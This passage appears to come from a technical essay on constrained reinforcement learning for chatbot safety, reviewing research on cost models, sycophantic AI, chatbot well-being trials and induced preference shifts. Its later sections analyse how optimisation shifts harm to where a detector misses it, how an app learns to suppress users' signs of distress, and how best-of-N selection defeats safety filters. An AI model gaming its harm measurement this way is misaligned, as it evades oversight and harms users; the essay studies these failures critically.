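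Chittepu and colleagues move the adjustment to the moment of use. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), leaves the chatbot unchanged. In its main form, it generates several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, the developer samples answers to a small set of prompts and minimises

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]+\lambda d.$$

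At each λ, the slope of g is the budget minus the average cost. Since the average cost falls as λ rises, a simple search finds the λ at which the average cost equals the budget. The developer can therefore change the budget without retraining the chatbot.

The same mathematics shows why a fixed weight can work better for chatbots than for the original app. Suppose the app has to stay close to a policy that prompts on half of all days, with β = 1. The best share of distressed days to prompt on is then σ(1.5 − λ), and a fixed λ of 2.6 makes this one quarter. Staying close to that policy also means the app prompts on only 73% of calm days. By this reasoning, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier should do as well as the adaptive one, if both stay equally close to the starting model. Perhaps none of the seven weights was near enough to that multiplier, or changing the weight gradually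 made training easier. The adaptive method at least saves the designer from searching for the weight.

In tests on 1,024 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model, LARA set λ to 0.6 and achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the chatbot unchanged, but Safe RLHF's balance was better. LARA can only select from the answers the chatbot generates, and its λ may be wrong if real users' prompts differ from the sample. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error, but it is extremely loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and λ can be at most 2, reducing one term of the bound to 0.1 takes about 670 billion sampled answers per prompt.

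### What demonstrations leave out

A designer may also have records of people doing the job well. Inverse constrained learning tries to infer from these records the limits those people followed. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) draws boxes around the situations that appear in an expert's records and assigns a cost of 1 to everything outside them. A standard multiplier method then trains a new agent under this cost.

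Much of what lies outside the boxes is harmless, so the program also removes unnecessary rules. In a simple example, an expert crosses a square between opposite corners, going around a forbidden block. The boxes around the expert's paths produce six rules, most of which concern places where nobody would want to go. While the new agent trains, the program counts how often it breaks each rule and drops the rules it rarely breaks. Only the rule against the block remains, because the agent keeps trying to take a short cut through it. The expert never took that short cut, even though it would have earned more reward, so it was probably forbidden.

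This inference works only if the expert pursued the same reward as the new agent. Suppose a company trains the invented app on the records of human counsellors who never message clients at night. Night messages earn the app 0.5 units of engagement, so it keeps trying to send them and the program keeps the rule against them. But the counsellors earned nothing from engagement and may have been asleep. Their records would look the same whether night messages were harmful, useless or against an employer's policy.

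The reason matters when the task changes. Baert and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym's goal and box-pushing tasks. The table shows a simple robot's reward, with its true cost in brackets.

| Source of the rules | Robot reaching a goal | Robot pushing a box |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of reaching a goal | 13.9 (27.9) | 0.6 (54.5) |
| Demonstrations of pushing a box | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.6 (26.2) |

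The rules from the goal task were too lenient for the pushing task and doubled the cost. Those from the pushing task were so strict that the robot hardly ever reached a goal. Rules transferred better between robots doing the same task. The experts were simulated agents that knew the true hazards but still sometimes entered them, so the boxes may include some hazardous situations.

Baert and colleagues justify the boxes with a result about convex regions, in which the straight line between any two safe points is also safe. They state that joining boxes preserves convexity, which is not true in general. In their example, the two boxes form an L, and a straight line from one arm to the other can pass through the forbidden block.

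### Rules in plain language

A written rule can include its reason. For example, a rule against waking people at night still allows a silent notification. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a CMDP in which a program translates sentences such as "Do not reveal private data" into cost functions. It also proposes learning costs from good and bad examples together. The bad examples add some information that ordinary demonstrations lack, because someone has marked them as violations rather than merely avoiding them.

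The experiment tests only learning from examples. An agent must cross a grid of 25 rooms while avoiding a danger zone, and a second zone is added later. The agent receives its position as a sentence, but it learns the cost from paths that do or don't enter a danger zone, not from a written rule. The objective then includes this cost with a fixed weight of 0.5 instead of limiting it with a budget.

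With one danger zone, the learned cost reduced violations from 1.76 to 0.83 per run and raised the success rate from 16% to 21%. A version based on a small language model had no violations but reached the goal only 20% of the time. With a hand-written cost, the same language model succeeded 90% of the time, with 0.08 violations. Chua and colleagues emphasise the lack of violations, but an agent can easily avoid danger zones by staying near the start.

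A translator would also have to interpret vague words. "Do not pressure a user in distress" doesn't define pressure, so either the program or the people who label its examples must decide what counts.

### Whose judgement counts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how well users judge the advice they are given about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a randomly assigned chatbot, either a flattering one or one that was readier to disagree.

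| Effect of flattering AI, compared with the other version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |

People thus gave higher ratings to the responses that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated quality, not harm, but people who trust a response are unlikely to report it as harmful. A cost model trained on such ratings would probably give flattery a low cost, so a budget would not restrain it.

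The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, at about half a point on a seven-point scale for willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what people later did. No outsider had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The version in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), under the same title, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same conclusion about repair.

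Users can still provide good evidence if the designer asks about their plans or mood instead of asking them to rate responses. The same participants who overrated the flattering responses also reported how willing they were to make amends, and their answers showed the responses' effect. A company could randomly vary its chatbot's style, ask users these questions, and base the cost on the differences between groups. This requires many more users than collecting ratings does, and it measures the effect of a style rather than of a single answer.

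Bystanders have nothing to gain from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared AI models with bystanders on Reddit, using 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit answer said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

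The 51% partly reflects how the researchers chose the posts. Because Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, any disagreement with Reddit counted as siding with the poster, whether it came from flattery or a different view of the case. Reddit users also hear only one side, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human answers probably reflect American norms. Bystanders can judge whether someone behaved badly, but they know little about how a reply will affect a person they have never met.

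Clinicians know more about such effects, but they are expensive and often disagree, as OpenAI found when it evaluated ChatGPT. Their training also covers some harms better than others. A psychiatrist has expertise on whether a reply might worsen someone's depression, but no special authority on whether someone owes a friend an apology.

AI graders are cheap enough to score every message. In Safe RLHF, GPT-4 and human judges both preferred the final chatbot to the original, but they disagreed on whether its helpfulness or harmlessness had improved more. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, the chatbot gained 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness according to GPT-4, and 364 and 238 according to the human judges.

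In the tests of LARA, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from a pair of trained reward and cost models. The GPT ratings also barely changed with λ, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT merges both qualities into one general impression, and they recommend using the trained models to check the trade-off. But those models came from the makers of Safe RLHF, and LARA's cost model learned from the same group's data, so it may share their errors. The paper includes no human ratings that could show whether it does.

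A model that flatters users may also be too lenient when it grades another model's flattery. If it tells half of these Reddit authors that they did nothing wrong, it may rate the same answer from another model as harmless. Grading a response is a different task from writing one, so a designer should test whether the grader is lenient, using conflicts with known verdicts, including some in which the author was in the right.

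### When raters disagree on principle

Adding raters can reduce the effect of carelessness but not of real disagreement. Suppose a user of the invented app asks what to do about a difficult father, and 100 raters judge three possible replies. The first advises breaking off contact. Half the raters call it harmful because they believe children owe their parents loyalty, and half call it safe. The second advises reconciliation, and the same two groups give the opposite labels. The third says only the user can decide, and 10 raters call it harmful.

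If the cost model fits the labels alone, the cost of each reply is

$$C=\log\frac{\text{share of raters who call it harmful}}{\text{share who call it safe}}.$$

The first two replies each have a cost of 0 and the third has a cost of −2.2. A cost of 0 should indicate a borderline case, but no rater thinks either reply is borderline. Training to reduce cost would favour the third reply, but the average doesn't show whether that reply is wisely restrained or abandons someone who needed an answer.

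The outcome can also depend on which raters the company hires. If 60 of the 100 raters believe in loyalty to parents, breaking off contact has a cost of 0.41 and reconciliation has a cost of −0.41. The app would then treat reconciliation as safe for everyone, including users whom the other 40 raters would want to protect from it. Hiring 10,000 raters in the same proportions would produce the same costs.

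Safe RLHF partly avoids such conflicts by counting controversial topics as a category of harm. That suits a company that wants its chatbot to stay out of politics, but a support app can't avoid controversy about families, religion or sex without failing many of the people who need it. The 66.53% agreement on safety doesn't separate careless disagreement from principled disagreement. To tell them apart, a designer could ask raters for their reasons or have them judge the same answers again, since careless raters would change their judgements more often than raters with principled objections.

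A designer who keeps the individual labels can use a rule other than the average. For example, the app could treat a reply as harmful if at least a fifth of raters object. This rule would exclude both pieces of advice about the father and leave only the third reply. The rule protects minorities from harms that most people overlook, but it also lets a minority block advice that most people want.

Training a separate cost model for each group of raters would let the app apply the standards of people who share the user's values. This is reasonable when the user would bear the harm. But advice to break off contact also affects the father, and people who share the user's outlook may not be the best judges of what is fair to him. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than the comparison version did. A cost model trained only on the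 judgements of like-minded raters could have the same bias.

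## Charging a delayed harm to the actions that caused it

Raters judge messages one at a time, so they could miss a harm that builds up over weeks even if they agreed about everything. Suppose a user of the invented support app gradually stops seeing friends and on day 60 reports feeling much lonelier. By then the app has sent about fifty prompts, none of them harmful on its own, and the user has also changed jobs. The designer can record the loneliness as a CMDP cost on day 60. The training algorithm then has to estimate how much of that cost came from each prompt and how much from the new job.

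### How discounting shrinks a late harm

A discount factor can make most of the cost disappear before that question arises. A harm 60 days away keeps only this share of its weight:

$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.05,\qquad 0.99^{60}\approx 0.55.$$

With a daily discount factor γ of 0.95, a harm sixty days from now has to be about 22 times as large as a harm today to use up the same share of the budget. This seemingly technical setting can determine whether the app learns to avoid a delayed harm. Suppose a prompt earns 1.5 units of engagement now and causes a harm of 10 sixty days later, and the multiplier λ is 1. At γ = 0.95, training subtracts only 0.46 for the harm, so the app learns to send the prompt. At γ = 0.99, training subtracts 5.5, so the app learns not to send it.

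One defence of discounting is that the process may end early. If 5% of users leave the app each day, only about 5% of today's users will still be there on day 60, so a discount factor of 0.95 weights their future engagement correctly. This justifies discounting the reward but not the cost, because loneliness doesn't end when someone deletes the app.

The designer could keep a discount factor of 0.95 for the reward and use 0.99 for the cost. The weight of cost relative to reward then grows by about 4% a day and is 12 times its starting level after 60 days, so the best policy sends its harmful prompts early and then stops. The linear program also no longer applies in its simple form, because its occupancy measure uses a single discount factor.

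Removing the discount and fixing a last day gives the late harm its full weight, but the effect of one prompt is still hard to detect. Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and one prompt raises a user's later score by 0.1. A company that randomly sent or withheld that prompt would need about 56,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Training involves estimating the effects of fifty prompts at once from equally noisy scores.

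### When the state leaves out the past

Harm that builds up also depends on what happened before, which the app's two states (calm and distressed) don't record. In another variant of the app, a prompt on a distressed day has a cost of 1 only if the app also prompted on the user's previous distressed day. A policy without memory that prompts with probability 0.5 on each of the six distressed days has an expected cost of 5 × 0.5² = 1.25. A policy with a memory of its last decision can prompt on every other distressed day, which gives the same number of prompts and the same reward on average, at zero cost.

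The omission also distorts the cost itself. If the old app always prompted, five of its six prompts on distressed days were harmful, so the cost estimated from its records is 0.83 per prompt. For an app that prompted on one distressed day in four, the estimate would be 0.21. Both estimates depend on how often the app prompted on distressed days, so each becomes wrong when training changes the policy.

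The simplest repair is to add past exposure to the state. If a_t is 1 when the app sends a prompt and 0 otherwise, a running total that fades is

$$E_{t+1}=\kappa E_t+a_t,\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

Oralytics, the dental-care app, uses a similar recency-weighted average in its burden term. The designer's choice of κ determines how long past prompts count. After 30 days, a prompt keeps 55% of its original weight if κ is 0.98, but only 4% if κ is 0.9. A state with the lower value couldn't represent a harm that takes two months to form. The total also counts five curt reminders the same as five intimate conversations, unless the designer counts the two kinds separately.

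### Labels on whole histories

A designer who doesn't know what to count can ask people to label entire histories as safe or unsafe and train a model to find the pattern. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, do this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary h of the history from one step to the next. At each step, the network outputs a probability p_t that the step is safe given that summary. The probability that the whole history is safe is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

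$$\log P(\text{history is safe})=\sum_{t}\log p_t .$$

Each step therefore has a cost of −log p_t, which ordinary constrained training can use. If the network assigns three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5, the history has a 49% chance of being safe, and almost all the cost falls on the third step. The policy also receives h, so it can act more cautiously after risky steps.

The original limit requires at least a share d of histories to be safe. Low and Kumar train against a stricter limit, in which the expected total of −log p_t can't exceed −log d, or 0.105 when d = 0.9. How much stricter it is depends on how sure the network is. If the network gives every safe history a probability of 1 of being safe and every unsafe one 0.01, each unsafe history has a total of 4.6, and the stricter limit allows only two unsafe histories in a hundred instead of ten. If it gives the unsafe ones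 0.0001, the stricter limit allows only one in a hundred.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. In one, a walking robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and in another, a vehicle could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, an agent that learned without any safety limit produced about 400,000 training histories, which a script labelled. The network classified histories with 97–99% accuracy. In the robot and vehicle tasks, the full method learned policies that met or came close to the target of 90% safe histories. A version whose policy didn't receive h as an input did worse in three of these tasks, and a version that used the original limit instead of the stricter one missed the target in all of them.

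A support app couldn't collect data this way, because it would need the records of 400,000 users of an app with no safeguards, and no script could label them. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reduces the number of labels needed. After each step, its network estimates the probability that the history has not yet broken the limit. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step, that step's cost is log 3, or about 1.1. As the policy changes, the method collects new labels for the histories whose total cost it estimates least reliably.

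TraCeS stayed within a hidden cost limit of 25 on all eight robot tasks, using between 2,700 and 5,900 labelled histories per task. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the limit used 6,000 or 12,000 histories and met the limit on three tasks. A standard multiplier method that was given the true cost exceeded the limit on three tasks, although it earned more reward than TraCeS on seven of the eight.

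Most of these labels came from checkpoints along the way. When each history had only one label at its end, as a questionnaire on day 60 would provide, TraCeS exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. Low and colleagues describe it as robust to moderate errors in the labels, but a hopping robot went over the limit (33.9) when only 5% of labels were wrong. With 20% wrong, TraCeS exceeded the limit on three of four tasks. The error rate estimated earlier for clinicians judging chatbot responses was about 15%.

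The method also assumes that a violation is permanent, which suits a crash better than distress, from which people recover. More basically, it assigns a high cost to steps that are common in rejected histories and rare in accepted ones. Low and colleagues say that these costs are substitutes that are useful for control but may not match the true ones. In a simulator, the label depends only on what the robot did, so this correlation usually identifies the right steps. But a user's loneliness has causes that the log doesn't record. If people who are becoming isolated chat at three in the morning, the network will assign high costs to those conversations, even if they helped.

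### What the chatbot trials randomised

Random assignment can separate these explanations, because the groups then differ only by chance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use of it (1 to 5).

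The table gives the regression coefficients at week four, after adjustment for each person's starting level.

| Difference | Randomised? | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of free topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
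| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.04 points in loneliness is about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start, which was 0.77 points. People who spent more time also had less contact with others (−0.05), but they chose how much time to spend. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

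The first three rows also adjust for daily time, which the assignment had changed, so they aren't pure randomised comparisons either. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If longer use is harmful, the adjustment removes the part of the voices' effect that comes from longer use. On average, both loneliness and contact with others fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the season could explain this, since the study had no group without a chatbot.

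The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed ordinary use without random assignment. Automated classifiers searched over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months and received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The classifiers found more emotional cues among heavy users, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of them. The survey differences were small, and people chose whether to respond.

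The two papers report opposite results for voice and text. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned users to voice or text at random, text conversations were more emotional. The trial counted messages and the other analysis counted conversations, which may explain part of the reversal. But ordinary users also choose when to talk and when to type, and many probably type for work. A cost model trained on the ordinary records would have attributed the difference to voice, even though it reversed under random assignment.

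*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that varied the chatbot's manner directly, by adjusting a language model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, from cold and formal to very warm, for a conversation every weekday over four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

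The warmer versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish for future AI companionship by nearly 6, compared with the colder versions. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderately warm setting, so a budget on attachment would restrict the style a company would choose for engagement.

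Some harms may take longer than four weeks to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively later, and greater later use was associated with lower well-being. This indirect link between initial use and later well-being was weak, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, and there was no significant direct link. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for much of the association, but the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, together with well-being, so they can't tell which came first. The study was also not randomized, 63% of participants dropped out, and the statistical correction for dropout can't account for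 unmeasured differences.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks may come from patterns of use even when no single exchange is harmful. That is plausible, although they did not examine individual exchanges. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial with the AI-free comparison that the others lacked. It assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, with about 90 people per group, such a trial would miss an effect smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations more than half the time.

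None of these studies gives a cost for a single message. The MIT and OpenAI trial produced over 300,000 messages, about 300 per person, but only one set of final scores for each person. Dividing a difference of 0.04 points by 300 would assign the same cost to every message, including both recipes and declarations of love. The trials estimate the difference in total cost between two whole policies, J_c(π) − J_c(π′). Training needs the cost advantage A_c(s, a) of one action in one situation, and many different sets of advantages would produce the same difference.

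A designer can still use such results by defining each action to cover a longer period. If the system chooses a conversational style for each user once a month, the style is the action and the month is the step. A trial like that of Kirk and colleagues then measures the cost of an action directly, though only for the few styles it tested. The budget would apply to the choice of style rather than to individual messages.

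### Harm compared with what

A random comparison also supplies something that logs lack, namely what would have happened otherwise. If Y₁ is the number of distressed days a user has with the app and Y₀ the number without it, the app's average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0],$$

and nobody ever observes both numbers for the same person. Suppose the invented app's heavy users are distressed on 10 days a month and its light users on 4. Without the app, the heavy users would have had 12 such days and the light users 4.5. Distressed people use the app more, and it helps them most. A cost based on the logs would charge heavy use with 6 extra days of distress, and training would restrict the app for the people who benefit from it.

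The company could estimate the effect of time spent by randomly capping some users' daily minutes. The MIT and OpenAI trial let participants decide how much time to spend. The company would have to exempt anyone in crisis from the cap, so the result wouldn't cover the users it most needs to know about.

Even a perfect trial doesn't settle what the app should be compared with. The heavy users' 10 days are better than the 12 they would have had with no app. But if a counsellor would have brought the number down to 7, the same 10 days look like a harm of 3 days. Comparing the app with a counsellor seems unfair if the user is on a long waiting list and has no counsellor available. The comparison seems fairer if the user cancelled an appointment because the app was easier.

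An average effect can also hide harm to individuals. If half the users are distressed with the app and half are distressed without it, the app may have no effect on anyone, or it may help half of them and harm the other half. The average effect is zero in both cases, so they count the same against a budget on that average.

### Randomising each message and measuring sooner

Micro-randomised trials come closer to measuring a cost for each action. At every decision point, such as once a day, the app sends or withholds a message at random with a known probability, and researchers compare outcomes soon afterwards with and without the message. If 100 users of the invented app each have six distressed days and the app prompts on half of them, the trial compares about 300 days with a prompt to 300 without. If mood the next day has a standard deviation of 2 points and the days are independent, the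 trial can detect an effect of about half a point. Since the app also assigned the earlier prompts at random, researchers can check whether a fifth prompt does more harm than a first, which would give a cost that depends on how many prompts the user has already received.

The method works only for effects that appear quickly. Its estimates also depend on the other messages in the trial, because a prompt that is harmless in a week with few messages may be harmful after ten others. People have to report their mood equally often with and without a prompt, but an annoyed user may stop answering. Some decisions can't be randomized, such as whether to send a helpline number to someone in danger.

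For slow harms, researchers can look for a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for this in 1989. If A is the action, S the surrogate and Y the later harm,

$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S),$$

so once S is known, the action tells researchers nothing more about Y. The condition fails if the action also affects Y by another route. For example, a chatbot might improve someone's mood each evening while taking up the time in which they would have called a friend.

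Mood after a conversation seems to be a poor surrogate for later emotional health. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions made people feel 2.5 points more positive straight after chatting, but their emotional health was no better after a month. Engagement in the first session was also a poor guide to later sessions. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at parting is a more promising warning sign because it grew over the weeks, but nobody has shown that it predicts a later decline in health.

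If a good surrogate existed, a designer could combine the two approaches. Suppose a micro-randomised trial found that a certain kind of message raises next-day attachment by 0.5 points, and a long study found that each point leads to 0.02 extra distressed days over a year. The message would then have a cost of 0.01 distressed days. But the long study would have to show that attachment causes the distress. Randomising the chatbot's style could show this only if style affects distress only through attachment.

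### When the system changes the person who reports the harm

All of this assumes that a user's reports mean the same thing at the end as at the start. After four weeks, participants who had talked to the warmer versions wanted more AI companionship than the others and saw the AI as more like a friend (by 14 points out of 100). A single session had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later. Ratings of how helpful the AI was stayed the same. But someone who has come to see a chatbot as a friend may no longer consider an evening spent with it wasted.

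Suppose the invented app asks users to set a limit on how many evenings a week they should spend chatting. A user who chats on five evenings first sets a limit of two, then raises it to six after a month. If the cost is the number of evenings over the limit, it is 3 under the first answer and 0 under the second. A policy that raises people's limits can therefore meet the budget without changing how much they chat. If the cost uses each user's latest answer, training favours such a policy because it lowers the cost, even if nobody intends this.

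In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues address this problem for systems that choose what to show people. They train a model on users' past choices to predict, before deployment, how a new recommendation policy would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with two safer reference points, the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. Training penalises policies whose recommendations suit the predicted preferences but not the reference ones.

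To see how the penalty can work, suppose a user at first values an evening chatting with an app at 2 and an evening with friends at 5. After a month with the app, which is very engaging, the user values chatting at 6. After a month of random suggestions, that value would have been 3. If the app goes by current preferences, it suggests another evening of chatting. If it gives equal weight to the user's initial preferences, current preferences and the preferences they would have had after random suggestions, chatting scores 3.7 and friends score 5, so it suggests seeing friends.

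In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe shifts than systems trained without it. The method's estimates ranked the systems in the same order as the simulator's true values. With real users, there are no true values to check the estimates against, so the paper suggests testing whether the model predicts behaviour. It also states that the method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

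The reference points are harder to find for a chatbot than for a recommender, because random recommendations are possible but random replies would be useless. A cold, formal chatbot may not be a neutral substitute, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the colder versions more engaging as the weeks went by. Any version that people use for a month may change what they want from the next one.

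It is also unclear which version of the person should judge. Trusting only the person at the start would count every change of mind as damage, including the changes people seek from therapy. Someone with depression may want to be left alone in January and be grateful in June that an app kept encouraging them to go out. Someone else may want to keep their evenings free in January and be glad in June that the app fills them. In both cases, the earlier person objects and the later one approves, so a rule based only on timing cannot accept the first change and reject the second. Most people who would treat the cases differently would ask how the change came about, for instance whether the user had agreed to it and could have stopped, but the earlier and later preferences don't contain that information.

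## Testing whether a lower measured cost means less harm

Training relies on a measurement of harm, and every measurement misses some harm. A harmful action brings the same reward whether or not the measurement records it, so training can meet the cost budget by shifting harm to where it isn't measured.

### More harm within the same budget

Suppose the invented support app can't observe distress directly and uses a detector that flags 60% of distressed days and no calm ones. Of the six distressed days in a month, the detector flags 3.6 on average and misses 2.4. The measured cost is the number of prompts on flagged days, and its budget is 1.5.

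Before training, the app ignores the detector and prompts at random on 42% of all days. It sends 1.5 prompts on flagged days and 1.0 on distressed days that the detector misses, so the measured cost is 1.5 and the true cost is 2.5. A company that compared the detector with users' own reports at this stage would find that the detector misses 40% of harmful prompts.

Training changes which days the app prompts on. Prompts on unflagged days have no measured cost, so the app sends one on every such day, including the 2.4 distressed ones. It still uses its budget of 1.5 on flagged days, so the true cost is now 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9.

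| Policy (invented app with the detector) | Measured cost | True cost | Harmful prompts missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, ignoring the detector | 1.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 13.75 |
| After training, budget of 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 62% | 29.85 |
| After training, budget of 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 100% | 27.6 |

The detector is as accurate after training as before. The company's estimate of 40% was an average over the old policy's prompts, and the new policy sends more of its prompts where the detector fails. Correcting the budget for the old error doesn't solve this. If the company cuts the budget to 0.9, expecting a true cost of 1.5, the true cost is 3.3. Even with a budget of zero, the true cost is 2.4.

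This can happen even if the app has no representation of the detector's weaknesses, because training reinforces prompting on days when prompts bring engagement without a penalty.

The app may also change how much evidence of distress there is to detect. Suppose the detector reads users' messages, and the app learns to answer bad news by cheerfully changing the subject. Users stop mentioning how they feel, so the detector flags only 30% of distressed days. The measured cost is still 1.5, but the true cost rises to 5.7.

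A detector that reports probabilities can do better. Suppose it assigns a 100% chance of distress to the 3.6 days it now flags, 30% to eight other days, and 0% to the rest, and suppose distress occurs on 2.4 of those eight days. If the cost of a prompt is the probability of distress that day, the best policy sends prompts on five of the eight days, which uses the whole budget of 1.5. On average, distress occurs on 1.5 of those five days, so the measured and true costs agree.

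The measured and true costs agree only if the app has no more information than the detector. Prompts bring more engagement on distressed days, so an app that could tell which of the uncertain days were distressed would prompt on all 2.4 distressed days, for a true cost of 2.4. A chatbot that processes a whole conversation may well have more information than a small classifier that scores one message.

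### Filters and judges under optimisation

Reward models have the same weakness. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to address it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score rewarded similarity to the wording of the real reply, and another rewarded matching its intent, such as asking or informing. When training maximised either score alone, text quality rose at first and then fell.

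Their most successful method held each score at its turning point and otherwise kept the model close to its original behaviour. It produced better text than using fixed weights on the scores. Targets 10% above or below the turning points gave worse results.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed the true measure of quality to find the turning points, and they used an average of other automatic text metrics in its place. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tried the approach with a reward model built on a language model, and also needed a separate "gold" model to locate the turning point. A designer could apply the same idea to a cost by watching for the point in training at which audited harm stops falling. Any further drop in the measured cost would probably reflect the detector's errors. But this requires audits during training as well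 as before it.

A safety filter's average error can also be a poor guide to how much harm gets through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate N answers, remove those that a safety model rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. In its toy example, 39% of answers are harmless and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The harmful answers' reward scores vary much more than the harmless ones', so a few are extremely high. As a result, the share of returned answers that are harmful rises from about 2% when N = 1 to 99.96% when N = 8,192.

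The effect was smaller with a real language model and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues used a separate classifier to decide which answers to 714 adversarial prompts were harmful. With a reward model from the Safe RLHF team, the harmful share of returned answers rose from 9.1% with one candidate answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, but the same candidate answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. The two models ranked the same harmful answers differently. A developer who tests only the filter therefore can't tell whether optimisation will make the filter's errors more or less common.

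Keeping the new policy close to the old one limits the damage. If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter was harmful before optimisation, Wachi and colleagues prove that the share afterwards is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

Here C is the average factor by which optimisation has raised the probability of the answers it now selects. If κ is 2.5% and C is 2, the bound is 18%, so the guarantee is weak even for a modest change.

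The closest real counterpart to the app's detector is Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report that, on responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones but never confidently flagged a harmless one. They used its scores as a reward for training two language models, without a budget. They then counted the responses that Jev confidently passed but another safety model, Qwen3Guard, classified as harmful.

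When the reward was Jev's probability, this missed harm fell in all 11 runs. In the main run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. The harm that Jev caught usually fell faster, so in most runs missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

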